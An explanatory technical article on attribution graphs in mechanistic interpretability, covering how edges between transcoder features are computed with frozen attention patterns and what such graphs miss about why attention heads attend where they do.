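# Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns, and how attention scores are traced to query and key features

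## What an attention head computes and what an attribution graph records

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, many of which a person can read as concepts (such as "Texas" or "Polish surname"), and its weighted edges show how much one piece contributed to another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in its present form in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

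To keep the edges simple, the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier word at each point in the text. A graph therefore shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved. Understanding the effects of this omission, and how it might be fixed, requires some knowledge of the model's parts.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

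A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the terms that most later work uses. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit. A higher logit makes that item more likely as the next token.

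The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the vector's original size. Only attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. A head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

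The additive structure makes attribution possible. If a vector is a sum, any component that reads it linearly also receives a sum, and we can calculate how much each term contributed.

### One attention head, step by step

Take a head that is computing its output at position $q$, and let $k$ be any position at or before $q$. Write $x_q$ and $x_k$ for the residual stream vectors at the two places. The head multiplies $x_q$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector and $x_k$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

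$$s_{qk} = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k$$

(In practice there is also a constant scaling factor, here folded into the weights, and many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.) The score is a single number, and the head computes one for every available key position. It then puts the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total:

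$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}$$

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. Together they form the head's attention pattern at $q$, and each one is an attention weight. Raising the score of one position lowers the weights on all the others. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the last score rises to 2, the weight on the first position drops to about 0.47, even though its score is unchanged.

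What remains is the copying. The head multiplies each $x_k$ by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the resulting vectors using the attention weights, and maps the average back into the residual stream with an output matrix $W_O$:

$$\text{out}_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_O W_V x_k$$

The four matrices only appear in two products, which Elhage and colleagues named the QK circuit ($W_Q^T W_K$) and the OV circuit ($W_O W_V$). The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there without affecting the attention pattern.

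The separation between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. In one-layer models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit of such a head makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay", whichever word is attending. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they frequently found mistakes of this sort.

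Two heads can also differ only in their QK circuits. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes a copying head as one whose OV circuit turns "the token here is X" into "say X". An induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, has the same type of OV circuit, so inspecting only what it copies would not reveal the induction. Its QK circuit makes it attend, when the current token is X, to a position whose preceding token was also X.

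Setting the QK circuit aside is mathematically convenient because, once the attention weights are known, the output formula above is linear in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice, recording every attention pattern the first time and substituting the recorded patterns the second time. In their attention-only models, the second run's logits are a linear function of the input tokens. They called this freezing the attention patterns, and saw it as a way to split the work into two steps: understanding the model given its patterns, which is the step attribution graphs are used for, and then understanding the patterns themselves.

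### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Real language models also have MLP layers, which remain nonlinear when attention patterns are frozen. MLP neurons are also hard to interpret, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that are active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. To label a feature, they collect the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

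A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to find such directions. It is a small network that takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, from which it tries to rebuild $x$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total feature activation, so the network tends to explain each vector with a few features. The vector $x$ is then the sum of the active features' decoder vectors (their columns of $W_{dec}$), each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant bias and the remaining error.

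SAEs describe what a model represents at one place, but they are less helpful for explaining how one feature produces another, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains. An SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. One can measure this influence for a given input, but the result applies only to that input. For example, if a "Polish last names" feature activates some later feature on one input, the measurement doesn't show whether an English-surname feature would have done the same, or whether the Polish feature could fire on another text without that effect.

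Their remedy, the transcoder, has the same architecture as an SAE but a different training target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, so it approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE approximates an activation vector. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable, so the change of target did not seem to make features harder to interpret.

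The gain is in the arithmetic. When transcoder feature $i$ has activation $z_i$, it adds $z_i$ times its decoder vector $d_i$ to the residual stream. A feature $j$ in a later layer reads the stream by taking the dot product with its encoder vector $e_j$ (its row of $W_{enc}$). The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is therefore

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt, because the model's weights fix the dot product. If the influence passes from one token to another through a head, the head's OV matrix goes between the two vectors and its attention weight multiplies the result.

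Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. But the resulting causal structure differs from the model's own, so if the model does pass the concept up through its layers, the graph does not show it.

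It is less clear than it seemed in 2025 that transcoder features are the right units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many late-layer features closely track a single MLP neuron, in both what they read and what they write. These features account for over half of the feature activations in those layers. The remaining features vary much more between training runs and match the MLP's computation less well. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding one trained linear correction preserved the model's output predictions better than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately and mostly missed fine-grained concepts such as particular two-word phrases. It seems wise to treat a transcoder feature as a convenient unit of description and to be wary of assuming that the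 model contains a matching part.

### The local replacement model and its graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model that is easier to interpret than the original but less accurate. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on about half of a test set. The set excluded easy cases by including only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Explaining the wrong output is of little use, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model's errors on the one prompt under study.

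The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model exactly on a given prompt. At every layer and position, it adds a fixed error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. It also holds the attention patterns constant at their values from the original model's run on that prompt, along with the denominators of layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. The model is called "local" because the error terms and patterns would be wrong on any other prompt.

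The error terms force the two models to agree exactly on the chosen prompt, however good or bad the transcoder is, so this agreement doesn't show that the models work in the same way. To test that, the researchers disturb features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which helped produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

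The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- input tokens, represented by their embeddings;
- active features, each at a particular token position;
- error nodes, one for each error term;
- outputs, which are the logits of likely next tokens.

An edge gives the direct linear effect of its source on its target, meaning the part that passes through no other feature. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, so they fully account for its activation, given the frozen parts. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain where errors come from. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a request for malware in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes,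 and the model's refusal could not be traced back past them.

The dot products between features are the same for every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to use them to draw a single wiring diagram of the whole model. They ran into interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so pairs that are never active together can still have large weights between them. A graph for one prompt avoids most of this interference by including only the features active on that prompt. It can still have millions of edges, and pruning with the default settings cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group nodes with similar roles by hand. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

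Researchers have since built attribution graphs for models other than Claude. Anthropic released the library *circuit-tracer*, which builds them for open-weight models, with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied the method to Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found, for instance, "accountant" features that led the largest model to write "an" instead of "a" before the noun had appeared. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text. Both papers use frozen attention patterns, and Hanna and Ameisen note that their edge values are exact only when the patterns are frozen.

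How much this matters depends on the prompt. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Its graph has a clear path to the output from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying that word's first letter. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affected the output by shaping attention patterns, and the graph has no edges for that effect.

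In other cases, the graph leaves out most of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier token "Sally". That is easy to guess without a graph, and the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that in many cases this gap kept them from understanding the crux of how a model did its task.

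## How feature-to-feature edges are computed when attention is held fixed

In the graph for the Aunt Sally prompt, an edge runs from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" output. Like every edge, it is a number. When the two ends lie at different tokens, that number depends on what the attention heads copy from one to the other. The calculation starts from the output of a single head at position $q$:

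$$\text{out}_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is short for $W_O W_V$, the head's OV circuit.

### Two ways for a change to pass through a head

Suppose something earlier in the model changes the residual stream slightly, by $\delta x_k$ at each position $k$. This affects both factors in the sum. The residual stream is the content that the head copies, and it also determines the attention weights, through the queries and keys. The product rule of calculus therefore splits the change in the output into two terms:

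$$\delta\,\text{out}_q \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, \delta x_k}_{\text{value term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \delta A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k}_{\text{attention term}}$$

The value term covers changes in the content with the attention weights held at their original values, and the attention term covers changes in the weights with the original content.

For example, take a head that attends to two positions with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Say that the content there is worth 3 and 1 to some later feature, so that the head supplies 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Now a small upstream change raises the 3 to 3.1 and also shifts the weights to 0.82 and 0.18. The value term is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The attention term is 0.02 × 3 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.04. Together they make 0.12, which is close to the true change of 0.122. (The remaining 0.002 comes from multiplying two small changes together, which the product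 rule ignores.)

Freezing attention means setting every $\delta A_{qk}$ to zero. This keeps the value term and drops the attention term, so the calculated change would be 0.08. If a head attends only to other tokens, the features at position $q$ act on it only through its query, so they have no influence on its output in this calculation.

Attention is held fixed because there is no clear way to divide the attention term's effect among features. Suppose a feature at $q$ and a feature at $k$ together produce an attention score of 6, and neither produces any score without the other. Removing either one lowers the score by 6, so the effects of removing each feature add up to 12. The softmax makes the division harder, since each attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. Dunefsky and colleagues say they froze attention because earlier components act on a head through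 both its QK and its OV circuit, and the combined effect can be very nonlinear.

Once the attention weights are constants, the contributions of different features to the head's output add together. With the normalisation denominators also held constant and transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own activation function, which is applied after the feature's inputs are summed. The incoming edges can therefore account for all of that sum, called the feature's pre-activation, apart from any constant bias.

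### The edge formula

Take a source feature $s$ with activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a target feature $t$ with encoder vector $e_t$. If both are at the same token and no head intervenes, the edge is $z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$, as in the previous section. The general formula of Ameisen and colleagues puts a matrix between the two vectors. Slightly rearranged, it is

$$E_{s \to t} = z_s \; e_t^T\, J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

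The Jacobian $J_{s \to t}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream where the target reads it with respect to the residual stream where the source writes. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, with a different decoder vector for each, so its edge is the sum of one such product per layer, up to the target's layer.

An ordinary Jacobian would include the attention term. To exclude it, Ameisen and colleagues use a stop-gradient, which leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when calculating derivatives. They apply stop-gradients to the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the outputs of the MLP layers.

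The MLP outputs are on this list because the graph already shows a source's influence on a target through an MLP, as a chain of two or more edges through the features that replace that MLP. Letting derivatives flow through the MLP as well would count that influence twice. But nothing in the graph replaces the attention patterns, so the graph omits any influence that passes through them.

The other types of node need only small changes to the formula. For an edge from an input token or an error node, the token's embedding or the error vector replaces $z_s d_s$. For an edge into an output, Hanna and Ameisen replace the encoder vector with the output token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average makes sense because raising all logits equally leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

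### Routes through the model

The Jacobian looks opaque, but with attention frozen it has a simple structure. Each attention layer passes the residual stream on and adds the outputs of its heads. Take two layers with one head each, and write $H_1$ and $H_2$ for what the heads do with their patterns frozen. The effect of both layers is

$$(I + H_2)(I + H_1) = I + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1$$

where $I$ is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each term on the right is a route that information can take: straight along the residual stream, through one of the heads alone, or through both in turn. Elhage and colleagues introduced this trick of multiplying out the layers, which they call path expansion, and Ameisen and colleagues apply it to the Jacobian:

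$$J_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} \pi_p$$

The sum runs over all routes $p$ from the source's position and layer to the target's. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of the matrices for each step along the route. The matrix for a step along the residual stream is the identity. For a step through head $h$ from position $k$ to $q$, it is $A^h_{qk} W^h_{OV}$, the attention weight times the OV matrix.

Suppose a source feature at token 3 has activation 2, and a target feature sits at token 9 in the next layer. One head attends from token 9 to token 3 with weight 0.8. Passing the source's decoder vector through the head's OV matrix and taking the dot product with the target's encoder vector gives 1.5. The edge is then

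$$E_{s \to t} = 2 \times 0.8 \times 1.5 = 2.4$$

If the target also receives 0.9 from a token embedding, −0.5 from another feature and 0.4 from an error node, its pre-activation is 3.2. In the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature outputs its pre-activation if this exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise, so the target's activation is 3.2 if its threshold is below that. Switching off the source while attention stays frozen would lower the pre-activation to exactly 0.8, and the target would remain active only if its threshold were below 0.8.

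The contributions of parallel heads are added together, and the graph records only the total. If a second head in the same layer attends from token 9 to token 3 with weight 0.1, and its OV matrix gives a product of −3, it contributes 2 × 0.1 × (−3) = −0.6, and the edge falls from 2.4 to 1.8.

Heads that work in sequence multiply. Suppose a head in an early layer copies from token 3 to token 5 with weight 0.8, and a head in a later layer copies from token 5 to token 9 with weight 0.5. If the decoder vector, passed through both OV matrices, again has a dot product of 1.5 with the encoder vector, this route contributes

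$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.2$$

The same pair of heads may also connect token 3 to token 9 through token 6 or 7, and each intermediate token adds a separate path. Elhage and colleagues describe such a pair as a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, which sums over the intermediate tokens, and its OV matrix is $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. Virtual heads could do things that would be hard for a single head, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

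To find out how much these sequences matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer attention-only model several times with its attention patterns frozen. They first blocked the output of every head, leaving only the direct route from input to output. On the next run, they added back the output each head had computed in the first, which included routes through one head. Repeating this step included routes through two. The improvement in the model's predictions at each step measures how much routes of that length contribute. The two-head routes added little in this small model, though the researchers expected them to matter more in larger ones. The patterns had to be frozen because blocking a first-layer head would otherwise have changed where the second-layer heads attended.

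Routes through attention heads vary with the prompt because both the source feature's activation and the attention weights vary. For routes along the residual stream alone, only the activation varies, so they are much easier to study across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only these within-token routes when they averaged the connections between features over a large body of text, so their averages leave out everything that heads carry between tokens.

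### One backward pass per target

Listing the routes one by one would be hopeless in a deep model, because their number grows exponentially with the number of layers between source and target. Fortunately, the edges don't require it. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, works back one layer at a time and adds up all the routes as it goes. The procedure is as follows:

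1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the active features, the error terms, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators.
2. Choose a target node and insert its encoder vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads the residual stream.
3. Run a backward pass with the stop-gradients in place. This carries the vector back along the residual stream and through the OV matrices, scaling it by the attention weights on the way. Each earlier layer and position ends up with a vector of its own.
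4. At each place where a source writes, take the dot product of that vector with the source's output, which for a feature is $z_s d_s$. The result is the edge.
5. Repeat for the next target.

In the example, the backward pass turns the target's encoder vector into $0.8\, W_{OV}^T e_t$ at token 3. The dot product of this vector with the source's decoder vector is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 2.4 again. The same backward pass gives the edges from every other source to this target, with one more dot product per edge.

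Hanna and Ameisen describe how to do this in PyTorch, a neural network library. They detach the attention patterns, the denominators and the feature activations, so that these are constants when PyTorch computes derivatives. They then take the dot product of the residual stream with the target's encoder vector and differentiate the result.

Earlier methods of building feature graphs were slower or less accurate. One switched off each active feature and reran the model, which takes one run per feature. Another estimated the effects from the gradients of the unfrozen model, which is fast but approximate because the true effects are not linear. With frozen attention, the edges are exact, though only for the local replacement model.

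The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, since each needs its own backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens would need about 2,000 backward passes. The table of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes and would have some four million entries. To save time, they sometimes start from the outputs and keep a queue of features, first computing the edges into those that most influence the outputs. Hanna and Ameisen stopped at 7,500 features per graph and traced back from at most ten outputs, or fewer if those covered 95% of the model's probability. A graph then took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion.

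They used the *circuit-tracer* library, which takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and returns the table of edges along with tools for pruning it, drawing the graph and testing features by intervention. Earlier open-source software for feature circuits had handled models of up to 2 billion parameters. Part of the difficulty is memory, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library leaves the decoder vectors on disk until it needs them. It can also trace back from a combination of outputs, such as the difference between the logits of two words, which helps explain why the model preferred one to the other.

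### From the 2021 framework to current practice

Elhage and colleagues could trace paths through any number of attention layers, but not past an MLP. They could write down how tokens and heads contribute to the inputs of the first layer of neurons, but they could not expand further because their framework has no equivalent of the frozen attention pattern for the neurons' nonlinear activation function. They regarded this as the main gap in their work. Neurons with clear individual meanings would have helped, but they had found few of them.

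Transcoders offered a way past the MLPs, and in 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues combined them with frozen attention. They started from one target feature and one head. The contribution of token $k$ to the target through that head is

$$A_{qk}\,\left(W_{OV}^T\, e_t\right) \cdot x_k$$

The vector $x_k$ is itself a sum of earlier features, head outputs and the token's embedding, so the same step can be repeated further back. The attention weights also depend on those earlier components, but the paper treats the weights as fixed, following what it calls the standard practice of Elhage and colleagues. It concedes that this hides how features shape attention patterns, but argues that the OV circuit is very informative by itself.

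In Dunefsky and colleagues' approach, the vector $W_{OV}^T e_t$ can be read like a feature. It describes what a token would have to contain for the head to activate the target. They interpret such vectors by taking dot products with the embedding of every item in the vocabulary. For an encoder vector in the first layer of the small language model GPT-2, the highest-scoring items were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames, mainly Polish ones. Applied to $W_{OV}^T e_t$, the same calculation gives the tokens that would most activate the target if the head attended to them, but it doesn't show whether the head would do so.

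Dunefsky and colleagues searched for circuits greedily. At each step back from the target, they extended every path found so far in all possible ways and kept only the extensions with the largest contributions. At the end, they merged the paths into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues use the same arithmetic, but they compute the edges first and prune afterwards, according to each node's influence on the output through the whole graph. They also include error nodes as standard and use cross-layer transcoders. Their graphs lose the attention-head nodes that the earlier paths included, since each edge adds up the contributions of all the heads involved.

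Freezing attention patterns is still common in 2026 and has spread to models that process images. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them, uses the same product of decoder vector, frozen Jacobian and encoder vector. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the linear attribution to vision transformers and cites Dunefsky and colleagues for the derivation of routes through attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses the formula of Ameisen and colleagues and drops any edge whose size falls below a cutoff.

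The target can also be a linear probe instead of a feature or an output token. A linear probe is a direction in the residual stream that a simple classifier has learned to associate with a concept such as toxicity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces back from a probe by replacing the encoder vector with the probe's direction and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. Researchers can then investigate how a model came to represent a quotation as toxic even when the next word it produces is harmless.

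In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the graphs for the toxicity probe and for the next token contained partly different features. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing those features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. Still, the toxicity result is good evidence that frozen edges can identify features that matter for one purpose and not another.

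Attention can also be frozen without using transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits directly among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They freeze the weights $A_{qk}$ in each head's sum $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$, where $v_k$ is the head's value vector at position $k$. Without transcoders, they must also handle the neurons' activation function, which multiplies each neuron's input by a gate between zero and one that depends on the input. They freeze this gate too. They also halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both vary, so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

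Their experiments offer a rare comparison of frozen and unfrozen attribution. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as scoring "are" above "is" after "The parents". For each method, they selected the neurons with the highest attributions on 300 pairs of sentences, replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages, and checked on 40 further pairs whether the model still scored the right verb higher. The unfrozen method, integrated gradients, averages the model's ordinary gradients over a series of steps between the two sentences of a pair. The frozen method did better in almost all settings. With about 200 neurons, it reproduced the model's original behavior on the task nearly perfectly, and it needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

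This result is encouraging because Arora and colleagues ran the final check on the original model, without the linear replacements. Ordinary gradients were a worse guide to which neurons mattered, even though they include the attention term. One reason may be that gradients describe only very small changes and can be noisy in deep networks, so they can include the attention term without accounting for it correctly. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing attention, since the two methods also differ in how they treat the neurons and the normalisation. Agreement is also a fairly simple task, so success on it is little evidence of how well the method works on prompts where the difficulty lies in finding the right token to attend to.

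## What the frozen graph leaves out and why frozen tests do not show it

An edge between features at two tokens records how much of the target feature's input came from the source feature. Kamath and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which attention heads carried that input or why those heads attended to the source's token.

Each edge adds up the contributions of all the heads, so the graph doesn't show which heads were involved, though a finer calculation could list them separately. The total can also mislead when contributions cancel. If one head contributed 2.4 to an edge and another −2.4, the edge would be zero, and the graph would show no connection even though both heads contributed. Edges within a single token can have this problem too, because a head can attend to its own position, and its contribution is then added to what passes directly along the residual stream.

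A more serious gap is that the graph leaves out why attention heads attend where they do. Those reasons aren't part of the total that the edges add up to, so breaking the edges down further won't recover them.

### A complete sum with a missing cause

Suppose an attention head at the last token of a prompt can attend to two earlier tokens. The first has a content feature that would add 3 to a target feature if the head attended only to that token. The second has nothing that affects the target. A search feature at the last token acts through the head's QK circuit to give the first token an attention score of 2. The second token's score is 0, and both scores would be 0 without the search feature. The search feature has no direct connection to the target.

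The softmax turns scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the target receives 0.88 × 3 = 2.64. All of this comes from the content feature, so its edge equals the target's whole pre-activation, and the search feature has no edge.

If we remove the search feature and let the model recompute its attention, both scores become zero, both weights become 0.5, and the target receives 1.5. If the target's threshold is 2, it switches off. Whether the target is active therefore depends on the search feature, even though the graph accounts for 100% of the target's input without it.

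The edges correctly divide up the amount that arrived, but that amount can also depend on features that receive no share of it.

Features at other positions can have the same kind of hidden influence. A feature at the first token might raise that token's attention score without being copied by the head. A feature at the second token might lower that token's score, leaving more weight for the first. Many features presumably both supply content and direct attention. Those features do have an edge in the graph, but it reflects only the content.

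An earlier feature that mattered only because it activated the search feature also has no path to the output, so pruning will tend to delete it before a researcher looks at the graph.

### What the completeness and replacement scores count

Ameisen and colleagues evaluate their graphs with two scores. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the weights into each node sum to one.

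- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or input tokens and not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score follows paths back from the output to wherever they start, and gives the share that start at input tokens. The remaining paths start at error nodes.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose the output and every feature get 80% of their input from non-error nodes, and every path from the tokens to the output has three steps. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

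For one example graph, in which the 18-layer research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with as many features scored 0.78 and 0.37. Both scores are ratios of edges to edges, so an influence that has no edge is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The 0.80 therefore does not mean that the graph captures four-fifths of what the model did. In the example of the search feature, the target's completeness is 1. If transcoders reproduced the MLP layers without error, every unpruned graph would score 1 on both measures, even if it left out the computation that mattered most for the prompt.

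Pruning lowers the scores because Ameisen and colleagues count the deleted nodes as errors. On another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. The shortfalls of 0.13 and 0.42 measure reconstruction error and deleted nodes, not attention.

These scores influence which tools researchers build. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint review of circuit tracing. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder designs for GPT-2 on 260 prompts, using the replacement score to measure how much computation a graph captures. Cross-layer transcoders generally did best. The score seems a reasonable way to choose between substitutes for MLP layers, but a graph with a higher score still leaves out how the attention patterns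 were computed.

One measure from the original work does depend on attention. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the full replacement model's next-token predictions with the original model's, they let the replacement model compute its own attention patterns. If the transcoders' errors sent heads to the wrong tokens, the predictions would get worse. But even a perfect match would show only that the transcoders supply what the heads need. It would not explain why the heads attend where they do, because the replacement model reuses the original heads.

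### Three prompts

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the Aunt Sally prompt, edges run from the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" features at the end as well as straight to the output. None of them reflects the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is how an induction head would find "Sally", because that match does its work through attention scores. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier methods could already explain induction in small attention-only models, so that on this prompt their own method might be considered a step backwards. (Kamath and colleagues later found that heads in Haiku also look for names of aunts and uncles in particular.)

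Researchers know induction well enough to guess what the graph leaves out, but this is harder with a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, offering (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku chose B. The graph traces this answer to the "B" in the question, partly through a direct edge and partly through a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". "Say B" features appear just before the output.

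According to the graph, the model answered "B" because there was a "B" in the question. The question also contained an "A" and a "C", and the graph doesn't explain why the model didn't choose them. If the options were in a different order, we would expect a graph of the same shape with a different letter. The graph leaves out the step that required knowledge, which was recognising 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They could only conjecture how the features affected the answer, but Kamath and colleagues later confirmed that the features attract attention to the correct option.

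In the graph for the third prompt, about the National Digital Analytics Group, "National" has hardly any influence. The graph does contain features for being inside an acronym and for following an N at the start of one, so it includes the information that the first letter is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acted through attention patterns. If so, it may have helped the model work out that it had to begin with the D of "Digital", perhaps by matching the N to "National".

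That is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the graph. The prompt already supplies the N, so perhaps the model barely needed the word "National". The frozen graph looks the same whether a word had no influence or its influence went through attention. This makes the acronym graph easier to misread than the other two. An edge from "Sally" to "Sally" explains so little that something is clearly missing, whereas the acronym graph looks like a satisfying explanation with one unimportant word.

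### When freezing does little harm

Ameisen and colleagues consider freezing attention acceptable when attention patterns are not responsible for the interesting part, or "crux", of the computation. Heads may still have to move information between tokens, as long as the crux is what the model does with the information once it arrives.

A good example is GPT-2 completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses this task because earlier research had found that it depends heavily on MLP layers. Attention heads have to bring the "11" to the end of the prompt, and the graph shows a dense bundle of features running from that token to the last one. The main interest is in how the model turns an 11 into a preference for larger numbers. Using the graph, the researchers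 found relevant features, such as one that promotes years above about 15 and strongly suppresses lower ones. The results didn't fully match the earlier research, since some of the most influential features responded less to the starting year than the previously studied neurons did. But that looks like a problem with the transcoder's features more than with frozen attention.

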